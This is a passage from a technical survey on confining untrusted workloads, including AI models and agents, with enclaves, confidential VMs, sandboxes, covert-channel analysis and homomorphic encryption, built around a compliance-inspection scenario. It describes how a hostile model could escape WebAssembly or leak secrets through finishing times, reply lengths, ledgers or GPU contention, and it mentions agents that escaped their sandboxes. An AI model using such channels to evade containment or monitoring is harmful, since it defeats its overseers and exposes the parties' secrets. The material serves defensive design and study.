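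Restarting a module for every request would be slow. The virus scanner ClamAV took about 24 seconds to load its database but only 0.12 seconds to scan an email. Ryoan therefore saves a copy of the module's memory after it loads but before it receives any secrets. After each request, Ryoan restores only the parts that changed, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. The same method could keep a language model's weights loaded while erasing the data from each request.

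| Job | Input | Extra time with Ryoan |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images | 12 images | 27% |
| Filtering spam and scanning for viruses | 250 emails | 48% |
| Translating French into English | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |
| Predicting disease | 20,000 lists of health features | 419% |

The disease predictions slowed down most because each one needed only about a millisecond of computation, so buffering and resetting took up most of the time. Images took about two seconds each. A model that reads for minutes should have a slowdown closer to that of the images, although Hunt and colleagues used no accelerator. They ran the tests on a laptop and partly simulated the enclave's slowdown, because Ryoan needs features that Intel's processors did not yet have.

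A module can still leak data through the time it takes to finish. If it can choose among eight finishing times, it leaks three bits per request. A module with access to random numbers could leak a different, randomly chosen bit each time a customer sent the same data, and eventually reveal all of it. This matters for inspections because most of the company's records will be the same from week to week. Making every request take the same time would prevent these leaks, but Hunt and colleagues left that to future work.

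Ryoan also doesn't prevent leaks through processor caches, page faults, memory addresses or performance counters. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that any of these leaks can defeat Ryoan's purpose and say that hardware designers need to fix them. Ryoan cannot verify that a module does its job correctly. It also returns the answer to the data's owner without limiting its contents, so an inspection would still need a gate to do that.

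### Training a model with Chiron

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) used Ryoan for services that train a model on a customer's data. The provider wants to keep its training methods secret, and the customer wants to keep the data secret. The provider's code runs in the sandbox, where it can examine the data and choose a suitable model design. A standard machine-learning library, which customers can inspect, then trains the model inside the enclave but outside the sandbox. Several enclaves can share the work by exchanging the model's parameters in a pattern that does not depend on the data.

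The trained model can itself leak data, because neural networks can memorise their training data and a malicious provider could design one to output it in response to certain queries. Chiron therefore keeps the trained model in an enclave, protected by a key that the provider doesn't have, and only the customer who supplied the data can query it. The provider can still train a bad model on purpose, so customers have to test it on data they held back.

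The inspector would have the same problem if the model learned from the company's records. The updated weights could contain far more of the records than the verdicts could, so they could not go back to the inspector. Keeping them for the following week would let the workload retain information from one run to the next.

### 2cVM and its manifest

Ryoan handles one customer's request at a time. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for several organisations that want to combine their data and code, such as hospitals building a diagnostic model. Before they start, the organisations agree on a "Commitment Manifest", which lists the participants, the programs (called components) and their suppliers, the data each component may read, the connections between components, and who receives each output.

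A run has four stages:

1. One participant sends the manifest to the attestation agent, a trusted program inside a confidential virtual machine. The agent accepts only one manifest, and nobody can change it without resetting the machine.
2. Each participant requests an attestation report, which covers the machine's software and the agent's public key. The agent also returns the manifest, signed with the matching private key. The participant can therefore check both the software and the rules it will enforce.
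3. The participants submit their code and data. The agent compares the outside functions each component wants to use with those the manifest allows, and rejects any component that asks for something else.
4. Once everything has arrived, the agent connects the components and runs them. Each participant can collect only the outputs that the manifest assigns to it.

The components are WebAssembly programs and can interact only through functions they have declared. Thijsman and colleagues built a working prototype on an AMD EPYC server using SEV-SNP. The slowdown depended heavily on the job. Multiplying a matrix by a vector took about 6% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine, and a small model that recognises handwritten digits took 14% longer. Adding records to a database or looking them up took about twice as long, while reading a whole table took one and a half times as long.

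In the database tests, WebAssembly caused most of the delay, because it slows down programs that access scattered locations in a large memory. WebAssembly also forbids some arithmetic shortcuts. In an AMD confidential virtual machine, a version of the digit model that used those shortcuts and ran without WebAssembly was almost twice as fast. All these tests ran on the main processor, so they are a poor guide to how a large language model would perform on an accelerator.

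The manifest controls which connections exist, but not what passes through them. Thijsman and colleagues point out that a malicious component with permission to produce an output could hide secrets in it. They suggest placing a filter between such components and the outputs, but have not built one. They also leave defenses against side channels to the hardware makers, and defenses against timing attacks to future work.

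The prototype would not be safe for an inspection because it doesn't encrypt participants' connections or verify who they are. The company runs the network, so it could copy the inspector's weights on their way in, or collect the verdict by giving the inspector's name. Encrypted connections and identity checks are standard technology, and Thijsman and colleagues say a real deployment would need them.

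A harder problem is that the model, the agent and any filter share one operating system. If a hostile model escaped from WebAssembly and took over the kernel, it would control everything meant to confine it. In *Cabin*, Mei, Xia and colleagues (2024) tried to make such a takeover harder by using the privilege levels AMD provides within a confidential virtual machine. They ran untrusted programs at a lower privilege level than the main operating system, with a small trusted kernel in between. This slowed two sets of benchmarks by about 5% and 10%. But the programs' requests still reach the main operating system, which has to handle malicious ones safely.

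### MICA and attested channel policies

*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) puts each program in its own enclave and controls the connections between enclaves. Its system, MICA, extends the firmware that manages enclaves on Arm processors that support CCA. An ordinary enclave shares some memory with the host so that it can use disks and networks, and its attestation does not limit what it sends through that memory. MICA lets an enclave permanently give up its connections to the host and prove that it has done so.

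Each enclave submits a policy to the firmware after it has started. The policy can cover:

- **Memory shared with other enclaves.** It names the enclaves that may use each region and says whether each may read, write or run code there. The host has no access.
- **Memory shared with the host.** MICA removes any that the policy doesn't list. An enclave that may keep some is called a gateway.
- **Switches to the host.** A program hands control to the host when it makes a request or causes an event such as a page fault, and it could use these switches as signals. For each kind of switch, the policy can allow it, remove the information that goes with it, or block it.

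An enclave's policy can also set conditions for the enclaves it connects to. Suppose a trusted intake enclave passes the company's records to the model's enclave. The intake enclave's policy could require the model's enclave to have only one other connection, to the gate. If the model's policy also listed memory shared with the host, the firmware would find the conflict and shut down the model's enclave before opening the connection.

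Enclaves need the host's help to start, so they run without these restrictions until they submit their policies. Nobody should send them secrets until the policies are in force. A remote party can check that the policies are in force with a group attestation, a single signed report that covers the software, policy and open connections of every enclave in the group.

In one test, Al Sadi and colleagues built a service for screening videos. A gateway decrypted each video and passed it to an encoder. The encoder passed it to a program that checked for nudity and returned the result to the gateway. Each program could read only from the one before it and write only to the one after it. The encoder could see the whole video but had no way to send it to the host. Ordinary encoding and screening software ran unmodified.

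MICA adds 3,723 lines to the firmware, an increase of 7%. Enclaves took 2–4% longer to start, and each policy took about 1.5 seconds to submit and check. Group attestation took 246 milliseconds for two enclaves and 598 for three. These delays would not matter in a weekly inspection. The researchers measured them on a small development board that imitates CCA, so real chips may give different results.

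MICA does not inspect the data sent over a permitted connection, so the gateway still has to check the verdict. MICA also does not close channels based on timing or shared parts of the processor.

### Airlock

AI agents need to use files and websites during a task, so a gate that releases only one answer at the end would be too restrictive. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervising software in another. The design was a response to cases where agents had escaped their sandboxes, including several that OpenAI reported in October 2026.

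Airlock uses MICA's firmware to limit the agent's machine to two devices for reaching the outside world, one for network connections and one for files. The second machine operates both devices and runs the supervisor. When the agent tries to open a web page, the supervisor checks the address and the type of request against the user's policy and, if the policy allows it, makes the connection itself. The agent has only fake passwords and access keys, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in requests to approved sites.

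An agent that takes over its own operating system can send any request it likes, but the policy, the real passwords and the log are on a second machine. To reach them, it would have to find a flaw in the firmware or in the code that handles its requests. Users have to trust the second machine's own Linux kernel and supervising software.

Moving data between the two machines is slower than moving it within one. Network throughput fell by 51–70%. Throughput for most file operations fell by no more than 14%, but it fell by 35% when a program forced every small write to disk immediately. Ordinary tasks slowed much less because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. The average time on 12 benchmark tasks rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

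The agent in those tests used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. Airlock's policy allowed this, but any secrets the agent included in its requests would have gone to OpenAI. An inspection would therefore have to run the model locally and use a policy that allows only the four verdicts to leave.

Airlock can also record the agent's actions in an outside ledger that nobody can rewrite, and hold back each new encrypted web connection until its record is stored. This added another 4% to the average task. The ledger survives even if the agent later takes over the second machine, which is useful for investigating an incident. In an inspection, however, a hostile model could leak secrets through the ledger by creating and deleting files, because Airlock records each of these actions there. The company could also read the ledger to see which records the model focused on. Neither side should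 be able to open it unless there is a dispute.

Airlock does not block every signal between the agent and the host. The agent's machine still needs the host to imitate a few hardware settings, and a hostile agent could encode data in the values or timing of its requests for them. It could also send data through shared caches or by competing for other parts of the processor. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to stop these signals, and they exclude physical attacks.

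### How the designs compare

| | Ryoan | 2cVM | MICA | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the gate sits | In the workload's enclave | In the workload's virtual machine | In a separate gateway enclave | In a second virtual machine |
| What users must trust | Intel's processor and the sandbox | AMD's processor and firmware, and the virtual machine's kernel, WebAssembly software and agent | Arm's processor design, the extended firmware and the gateway | Arm's processor design, the extended firmware and everything in the second machine |
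| Ordinary software | Developers must recompile it | Developers must convert it to WebAssembly | Applications run unmodified, but the kernel needs changes | Agents run unmodified, but both kernels need changes |
| Channels not closed | Hardware channels; finishing time, usable once per request | Hardware channels, timing and hidden content in permitted outputs | Hardware channels and timing | Hardware channels, timing and requests for hardware settings |
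| Tested on | A laptop, partly simulated | An AMD server | A development board and an emulator | A development board and an emulator |

All four are research prototypes. MICA and Airlock offer the strongest separation between the workload and the gate, but no commercial processor supported CCA when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote their paper. They think Airlock could also work on Intel's processors, with changes that only Intel can make, and expect adapting it to AMD's to be more difficult.

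The channels that remain open are less dangerous to the company than to Ryoan's customers, whose data the module could signal to the host. In an inspection, the host belongs to the company, which already has the records, so the company needs to worry about such signals only if the inspector has an accomplice who can observe the machine, for example at a cloud provider. The inspector has more reason for concern, because the time the model spends on different records could reveal what the model looks for.

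### A manifest for the inspector and the company

The two sides could use 2cVM on an AMD server they can buy now, if they added encryption and identity checks and guarded the machine. The manifest would list two participants and two components, the inspector's model program and a gate whose source code both sides have read. The prototype lets only one component access files. If that component is the gate, it can pass the records to the model and receive a code in return, so the model needs no outside functions.

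The manifest would permit these channels:

| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Agent | The model's program, weights and fixed prompt |
| Company | Agent | This week's records |
| Gate | Model | The weights, prompt and records |
| Model | Gate | One of four codes |
| Gate | Output folder | One encrypted message of fixed length |
| Output folder | Inspector | That message, at nine on Monday |
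| Agent | Both sides | The attestation report, the signed manifest, and notices that submissions have arrived |

The model gets no clock, network connection, log or source of random numbers. Before sending the weights, the inspector makes the usual attestation checks on the chip, its firmware and the measured software (the kernel, the WebAssembly software and the agent). The inspector then checks that:

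- The key in the report matches the signature on the manifest.
- The manifest is the agreed one.
- The manifest includes a hash of the agreed gate.

The last check is an addition to the published design, in which the manifest lists who supplies each component and what it may use. Without a hash, the company could submit a different gate that requires the same permissions but always reports "compliant".

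The company makes the same checks, because a false agent or gate could also send out the company's records. It then confirms that the agent has accepted the inspector's program, that the program uses no outside functions, and that the encrypted message is the only output. The company should submit its records last, because the run starts automatically once everything has arrived.

The agent needs two more changes. In the prototype, participants can request a result while the program is running. If the inspector could tell which minute of an hour the run finished in, a hostile model could use the finishing time to send almost six extra bits, nearly three times what the verdict carries. The agent must therefore give the same reply to every request until nine on Monday. The prototype also produces no output if a component crashes, so the agent must be able to send "unable to tell" instead.

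The model could still attack the gate through a flaw in WebAssembly or the shared kernel. To reduce this risk, the two sides could put the gate in a second AMD confidential virtual machine, as Airlock does on Arm, and send the code between the two machines over an encrypted link. They would not need MICA's firmware to keep the model's machine off the network, because the company controls the hypervisor and has a strong reason to block all the machine's other connections. The inspector could use the second machine's attestation to confirm that the company had not replaced the gate.

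## Finding, measuring and narrowing covert channels

Ryoan, 2cVM, MICA and Airlock control the messages that a workload can send openly, but each leaves some channels through timing or shared hardware. The two sides in the inspector case need a way to find these channels and decide which ones matter. The usual analysis has four steps:

1. List everything the workload shares with the world outside its confinement, such as memory, caches and the network connection.
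2. For each item, work out whether the workload can influence it and whether an observer can sense the change.
3. Estimate how many bits per second the channel could carry.
4. Remove the channel, slow it down, or accept it.

### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, from the early 1980s, is a table for the first two steps. As Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* explains, each row is a resource and each column is a basic operation. An R in a cell means that the operation reveals something about the resource, and an M means that the operation modifies it. A small matrix for the inspection might look like this:

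| Resource | Workload reads a record | Workload submits a code | Inspector collects the verdict | Another program times its own memory reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | | M | R | |
| The time when the verdict is ready | M | M | R | |
| The load on main memory | M | | | R, M |
| The time when somebody last opened a record | M | | | |

A row is a possible channel if the workload has an M in it and an outsider has an R. The verdict meets this test, but it is the permitted output. The time at which the verdict is ready is a timing channel, because the workload can finish early or late and the inspector has a clock. The load on main memory becomes a channel if the other program belongs to an accomplice. No outsider can see when somebody last opened a record, so that row is harmless until the company adds a tool that shows it. The two sides should redo the matrix whenever they add an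 operation. They also have to trace chains of operations, because an operation that reads one resource and modifies another can carry information from the first to the second.

A matrix can reveal only the channels that use resources listed in its rows. Han and Talbot built their fastest channel on the units that check whether data is already in a graphics processor's cache. They had to work out how those units behave by timing chosen instructions. An analyst working only from published manuals would probably have omitted the units from the matrix.

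### Calculating capacity

Suppose a workload can send two signals, one lasting one second and the other lasting two. If it used them equally often, it would send one bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.67 bits per second. It can do slightly better. As with Kang and Moskowitz's delayed acknowledgements, the number of different messages that take t seconds follows the Fibonacci rule, N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). For long messages, N(t) grows by a constant factor x every second. Replacing N(t) with xᵗ and dividing by xᵗ⁻² gives

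$$x^2 = x + 1, \qquad x = \frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 1.618$$

Each extra second multiplies the number of possible messages by 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. To reach it, the workload has to use the short signal for about 62% of the signals it sends.

Noise lowers the capacity. If a channel sends r bits per second and a fraction p of them arrive wrong at random, an error-correcting code can deliver at most

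$$C = r\,\bigl[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

The channel that Song and colleagues found between two GPUs was almost free of errors at 20 bits per second. The error rate was 0.5% at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100. The formula gives 48 reliable bits per second when the sender transmits at 50 and 56 when it transmits at 100, so doubling the speed gains the sender very little.

### The time of release

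The same arithmetic applies to when a verdict leaves. If the workload can choose any second within an hour, its choice carries log₂ 3,600, or 11.8 bits, on top of the two bits in the verdict. An observer who can measure the time to the millisecond could receive 21.8 bits from that choice instead of 11.8.

| When the verdict leaves | Times an observer can tell apart | Extra bits per week | Weeks to leak a 128-bit key |
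|---|---|---|---|
| Any second the workload chooses within an hour | 3,600 | 11.8 | 10 |
| The same, plus a random delay of up to a minute | About 60 | 5.9 | 17 |
| The next quarter-hour | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Always at nine on Monday | 1 | 0 | 64 |

A random delay gives only limited protection, because the workload can space its signals a minute apart. Releasing output at a fixed time removes the channel if the gate controls the clock.

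### How slow is slow enough?

The Orange Book gave rough limits for covert channel speeds in 1985. It called a channel faster than 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

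These limits are far too high for an inspection. A channel of one bit per second leaks a 128-bit key in about two minutes. Even at one bit every ten seconds, it leaks about 60,000 bits in a week, 30,000 times as many as the verdict contains.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.12 trillion bits. At 20 bits per second, leaking it would take about 1,800 years, compared with 6.4 seconds for a 128-bit key. At the 44 megabits per second that Han and Talbot measured between programs on one GPU, leaking the model would take about seven hours.

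The inspector can still lose the whole model through a slow channel, because the company may already have an encrypted copy of the weights on its disks and need only the key.

### Measuring a real channel

Most hardware channels are too complicated to calculate, so researchers build a sender and a receiver and test them. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, set out a careful way to do this. The sender transmits a long random sequence of known signals while the receiver records its timings. The researchers then estimate the mutual information, which is the average number of bits that one timing reveals about the signal:

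$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here X is the signal, Y is the timing and H is Shannon's measure of uncertainty.

Random noise pushes this estimate above zero even when there is no channel. To allow for that, Ge and colleagues shuffle the timings so they no longer match the signals, repeat the estimate 100 times, and work out the highest value noise would plausibly produce. A result above that value is evidence of a leak, but a lower result doesn't prove the system is safe. A sender that encodes its signals more cleverly may also get more through than the test sender did.

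In a test on seL4, two programs had separate memory and separate parts of the cache but shared one copy of the kernel. One program sent signals by making one of three requests to the kernel, or none, and the other looked for traces of the kernel's work in the cache. Each signal took two milliseconds and carried 0.79 bits, which comes to 395 bits per second.

### Contention between accelerators

Song and colleagues' channel works through main memory. To send a 1, one GPU writes to many different pages of memory, and to send a 0 it pauses. A program on the other GPU measures how long it takes to read its own memory, which is longer when the first GPU is writing. The number of pages matters more than the amount of data, apparently because the IOMMU looks up each page and these lookups compete with the reads. Turning off the IOMMU made the signal disappear, but this is a poor remedy because the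 IOMMU also stops one GPU from reading another program's memory.

Separating the programs' memory is safer. When both GPUs used the same memory controller, the sender's activity slowed the receiver's reads by 336 nanoseconds. With different controllers, the difference was 0.3 nanoseconds.

The effect is also a side channel. Song and colleagues could rank a language model's replies by length almost perfectly by timing how long the slowdown lasted. The full attack worked in six of nine fresh runs of the larger models, and only when the replies came one at a time with gaps between them. For some models, the length also revealed whether the model had refused a request. The attack works only if the victim steadily moves data from its GPU to main memory. The attacker did no better than guessing against vLLM with LMCache, a production system that moves data in short bursts. As a defence, the researchers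 made the victim use a constant 256 megabytes of main memory, which also left the attacker guessing. They did not measure how much this would slow a real service.

Han and Talbot's channel is about two million times faster because the two programs share the GPU's processing units. Both programs read a clock on the GPU to stay in step, and the sender signals a 1 by keeping the cache-checking units busy. The peak rate rose from 20 megabits per second on the V100 to 27 on the A100 and 44 on the H100, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. Newer GPUs have more processing units, and each unit can send a bit in less time. Giving each program its own processing units, as NVIDIA's MIG does, should close this channel.

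### What encrypted replies reveal

Running nothing else on the inspection server prevents contention with an accomplice's program, but it doesn't hide what passes over the network. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it. Web encryption hides the words in each piece but preserves its length, apart from a small constant, so an eavesdropper sees the length of each piece and the delays between them.

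In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much that sequence reveals about the user's question. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. They kept 20 of the wordings for testing, so the classifiers could not rely on memorising the questions. They then projected the results to a network where one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could pick out 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms.

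The models in these tests were not trying to leak anything. If a hostile workload could choose among 16 lengths for each piece of a reply, it could send four bits per piece, or 2,000 bits in a 500-piece reply, to anyone watching the connection.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models resisted the attack better than most, possibly because they sent tokens in larger groups. The researchers also worked with providers on initial countermeasures.

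A service could instead wait until the reply is complete, pad it to a fixed length and send it at a fixed time. Users would dislike waiting as long for a short answer as for the longest one allowed. The inspector's gate already works this way, but the delay matters less there because nobody is watching a screen for the verdict.

### Time protection in seL4

Programs that share a processor can leak information through its caches. A receiver fills a cache with its own data, lets the sender run, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the sender used.

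Ge and colleagues designed "time protection" to prevent this in the operating system, without relying on the programs to cooperate. One part of the design divides the larger caches. A page of memory can go only in certain parts of a cache, which engineers call its colour, so the kernel can give each program pages of different colours. The number of colours is

$$\frac{\text{cache size}}{\text{places where one block can go} \times \text{page size}}$$

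The second-level cache on the Intel processor tested held 256 kilobytes. With eight places for each block and 4-kilobyte pages, it had eight colours. The innermost data cache held 32 kilobytes and had only one colour, so the kernel could not divide it.

When seL4 switches from one program to another, it therefore has to do several things:

- It clears the innermost caches and the other records of recent activity inside the processor core.
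- It changes to a separate copy of the kernel, kept in the next program's part of the cache.
- It reads the few remaining pieces of shared kernel data in a fixed order.
- It blocks device signals meant for the previous program, which could otherwise interrupt the next one at a chosen moment.
- It waits until a fixed time has passed, because clearing a cache takes longer when the last program has changed more of its contents.

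The results below are in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per signal.

| Channel | Before | After | Highest value that noise would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel, Intel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Innermost data cache, Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache, Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Second-level cache, Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Time taken to clear the caches, Arm | 1,400 | 210 | 237 |

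The large remaining leak on Intel seems to come from the prefetcher, which loads data that a program may need next. With the prefetcher off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits. The last Arm result is consistent with no leak, but the test was noisy enough to hide one.

Ge and colleagues treat any channel under one millibit as closed or negligible. That is reasonable for many systems, but 0.6 millibits every two milliseconds is 0.3 bits per second. If the remainder is a real leak, a sender with an ideal code could use it to send a 128-bit key in about seven minutes.

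The protection had little effect on speed. Most of the test programs ran less than 2% slower on Intel with half the cache, and less than 1% slower on Arm. Waiting for the fixed time added about 0.7% on Intel. Clearing only the innermost caches took about 27 microseconds at worst, including the slowdown afterwards, compared with 520 microseconds for all the caches.

Ordinary processors have no instruction that resets everything that can affect timing. *Time Protection*, a project page from the seL4 research group Trustworthy Systems, describes complete protection as impossible on present hardware. The group's partners at ETH Zurich have designed a new instruction for RISC-V processors, fence.t, that resets all the state inside a core that can affect timing. Buckley and colleagues found that separate kernels, used with fence.t, reduced the leak through kernel code from 9.6 millibits to 0.1,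 the level of noise. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) report that a version of the instruction for a faster and more complex RISC-V core closed all the on-core timing channels they measured.

### Proving that time protection works

Measurements can miss a channel, so the seL4 team also wants a proof. Manufacturers keep many details of modern processors secret, so nobody can list exactly which memory locations a processor will use and in what order. Buckley and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking every address the kernel might touch. They proved that if all those addresses stay within the current program's share of memory, and the hardware meets certain conditions, one program cannot learn another's secrets from timing. The result applies to a single core and to programs that are not allowed to communicate at all.

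The team still has to prove that seL4 satisfies the condition about addresses. In September, Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the original plan had broken more than 685 existing proofs. The team has since adopted the simpler approach of proving that the kernel's internal references never point outside the program's share. It is still working on the proofs for both the kernel's abstract model and its C code.

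The attempt has already exposed a mistake in Ge and colleagues' design, in which the kernel loads its shared data into the cache in advance to leave the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues realised that this is reliable only if the processor's rule for discarding old data is known. In measurements from Sison's talk, a similar method for shared memory still leaked when the memory area was too large.

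Even one-way communication can leak information back to the sender. If the company's intake program writes records into memory that the model can read, the model's reads change what is in the cache. The intake program can then time its own accesses to detect which parts the model read, which reveals what the inspector is looking for. Copying the records into separate memory prevents this leak but adds about 19–34% overhead to handling each page.

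None of this work covers accelerators or several cores running different programs at once, so time protection and seL4's secrecy proof would help only on the small computer that runs the gate.

### Data-oblivious execution

Another approach is to make a program behave the same way whatever its data says. A program is data-oblivious if its secrets never affect which instructions it runs or which memory addresses it uses. Suppose a program must choose between a and b according to a secret bit s. An ordinary "if" may take longer for one choice than for the other. A data-oblivious version always calculates

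$$s \times a + (1-s) \times b$$

which takes the same steps for both values of s. The cost is that the program has to do the work for both choices.

A fix for one leak can easily leave another. Han and Talbot attacked an encryption program whose table lookups depended on its key, and recovered the full 128-bit key from an H100 with 25 million timing samples. They then tried a table layout that avoids the delays used in that attack, and recovered the key from a different delay with one million samples. They timed the program directly on the GPU in both attacks, so a remote attacker would need more samples.

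*Granite* (2026) describes a way to prove that a processor's timing depends only on a stated list of things, such as memory addresses and branch outcomes. Data-oblivious code keeps secrets out of everything on that list, but this protects the secrets only if nothing else affects the processor's timing.

*BLACKOUT* (ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues, 2025) enforces the programmer's side in a CHERI processor. A program reaches secret data through special capabilities, and the processor marks everything calculated from that data. If the program tries to use a marked value as an address or to decide which instruction comes next, the processor stops it. Programs that were already data-oblivious ran 1.5% slower than on an ordinary CHERI processor, and 23.5% slower than on a processor with neither CHERI nor BLACKOUT. Earlier designs slowed programs by 8–35% at best, and some programs ran about ten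 times slower. The design is meant for honest programmers who make mistakes. To use it against a hostile workload, the company would need a trusted loader that gives the workload only the special capabilities.

Much of a language model's arithmetic is already the same for any text of a given length. The main exception is the number of tokens it writes, which can depend on the answer. Some models also send different tokens through different parts of the network, and some serving software guesses several easy tokens at once to save time. The two sides could turn off such shortcuts, pad every input to the same length and have the model always write the maximum number of tokens. If a typical answer needs 200 tokens and the maximum is 2,000, the writing stage would take about ten times as long.

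### Lipner's argument

Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that closing timing channels would slow a system too much. According to the Purdue notes' summary, a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed. To close timing channels, it would have to give each program a "virtual" time that depends only on what that program does. Lipner doubted that this was possible, since users also have clocks outside the system. Closing these channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", and might be impossible on machines where programs share physical resources.

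The argument is still strong for interactive services. If replies usually take five seconds but can take a minute, hiding the difference means making everyone wait a minute. Lipner's doubt about shared hardware has also held up. Ge and colleagues kept their overhead low partly by letting only one program run at a time, because they thought blocking signals through the memory bus was probably impossible on their hardware.

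Neither problem is serious for a weekly inspection. The workload doesn't need to share its server, and the verdict can wait until Monday. If a run usually takes two hours but could take ten, reserving ten hours uses about 6% of the week. At worst, the company has to buy a server that sits idle most of the time, which is a real expense but a reasonable one for an agreement both sides consider important.

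Lipner's point about outside clocks is harder to answer, because the company can measure the server's power use as well as the length of the run. Both could show which records needed the most computation. Reserving ten hours hides the length only if the server also looks busy after the model finishes. The simplest way to do this is to run dummy calculations until the ten hours end, much as Lampson suggested generating fake disk traffic. Smaller changes in power use during the real work would remain, and the inspector would have to accept them or pay for a steadier power supply.

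## Sealing the computation with cryptography instead

Dummy calculations can hide how long the inspector's model spends on each record, but the company can still study everything else about a server it owns. Cryptographic sealing gives the company much less to study, because the server computes on data that stays encrypted and only somebody with the key can read the result. The inspector doesn't have to trust the company's hardware to keep the model secret. But the calculation takes thousands of times longer, and encryption alone doesn't enforce a release limit.

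### Arithmetic on encrypted bits

Ordinary encryption protects data only until someone decrypts it for use. Fully homomorphic encryption lets anyone perform any calculation on encrypted data without the key. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) presents it as a way to let someone else process data without giving them access to it.

A toy version needs only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p, here 101. To encrypt a bit m, choose two random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and compute

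$$c = pq + 2r + m$$

Decryption takes the remainder when c is divided by p. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Step | Calculation | Ciphertext | Remainder | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1 | 101 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 1 | 714 | 7 | 1 |
| Encrypt 0 | 101 × 12 + 2 × 2 + 0 | 1,216 | 4 | 0 |
| Add the ciphertexts | 714 + 1,216 | 1,930 | 11 | 1 |
| Multiply the ciphertexts | 714 × 1,216 | 868,224 | 28 | 0 |

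Adding the ciphertexts gives an encrypted 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Multiplying them gives an encrypted 1 only if both are. Those two operations, with a constant 1, are enough to build any calculation, and the person doing the arithmetic doesn't need to know p.

The 2r is called noise, and it protects the key. If there were no noise and both bits were 0, the first two ciphertexts would be 707 and 1,212, and anyone could find p by computing the largest number that divides both. But noise grows with every operation. If the host multiplies the last result by 714 again, the remainder should be 28 × 7 = 196, which is more than 101. Dividing by 101 therefore leaves 95, an odd number, so the inspector would read 1 when the right answer is 0.

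Gentry's remedy is bootstrapping. The host receives an encrypted copy of the secret key and uses it to run the decryption procedure as an encrypted calculation. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with less noise. If the decryption procedure is simple enough, the host can refresh its results this way as often as it needs.

For language models, researchers mostly use CKKS, a scheme that works with polynomials instead of whole numbers. One ciphertext can hold tens of thousands of approximate decimal numbers, and the host adds or multiplies them all at once.

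### Running the inspection on encrypted weights

An inspection could work like this:

1. The inspector creates a public key, which can only encrypt, and a secret key, which never leaves the inspector's office.
2. The inspector encrypts the model's weights and prompt and sends them to the company, along with an encrypted copy of the secret key for bootstrapping.
3. The company runs the agreed calculation on its own server, combining its readable records with the encrypted weights. Everything it calculates from them is encrypted too.
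4. The calculation ends with the release gate, which keeps two encrypted bits and sets everything else in the ciphertext to zero.
5. The company sends that ciphertext at nine on Monday, and the inspector decrypts it.

The company knows the model's design (the number and order of its operations) but not its weights. It runs the gate itself, so it knows that the gate keeps only two bits. Two bits have four values, so every result is one of the four verdicts.

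Published systems usually reverse the roles. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a customer encrypts a prompt and a server processes it using weights the server can read. For an inspection, the company would encrypt its records and the inspector would run the model on them. The company would then decrypt the verdict, check that it is one of the four codes and pass it on.

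### Why the host sees the same steps every time

Under homomorphic encryption, the host can't read the secret data, so it can't use that data to decide whether to finish early, skip a calculation or read a particular part of memory. Like a data-oblivious program, it does the work for both branches of every "if" and repeats each loop a number of times fixed in advance.

The company's server carries out the same additions and multiplications whatever the weights are, so the company can't tell which records the model focused on most, and the model can't signal to an accomplice by varying the length of the run or the load on memory. The numbers inside the processor do change, and its power use changes slightly with them, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. Any pattern that revealed the model's secrets would also be a way to break the encryption.

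Fan and colleagues treat the model's design, the length of the text and the running time as public, so these stay visible. In the version where the company runs the model, the readable records could also leak through an ordinary side channel, although the model couldn't control what leaked. The computer that holds the secret key needs its own protection.

### What encryption leaves open

The inspector's secret key decrypts everything encrypted under it, including results that were never meant to leave the company's server. Many intermediate results contain details from the records, and the inspector could read any that a careless employee sent out. The release limit holds only if the company controls which ciphertexts leave. The danger is greater if the two sides rent a cloud server and both upload data encrypted under the inspector's key, because a cloud provider that sided with the inspector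 could hand over all the records.

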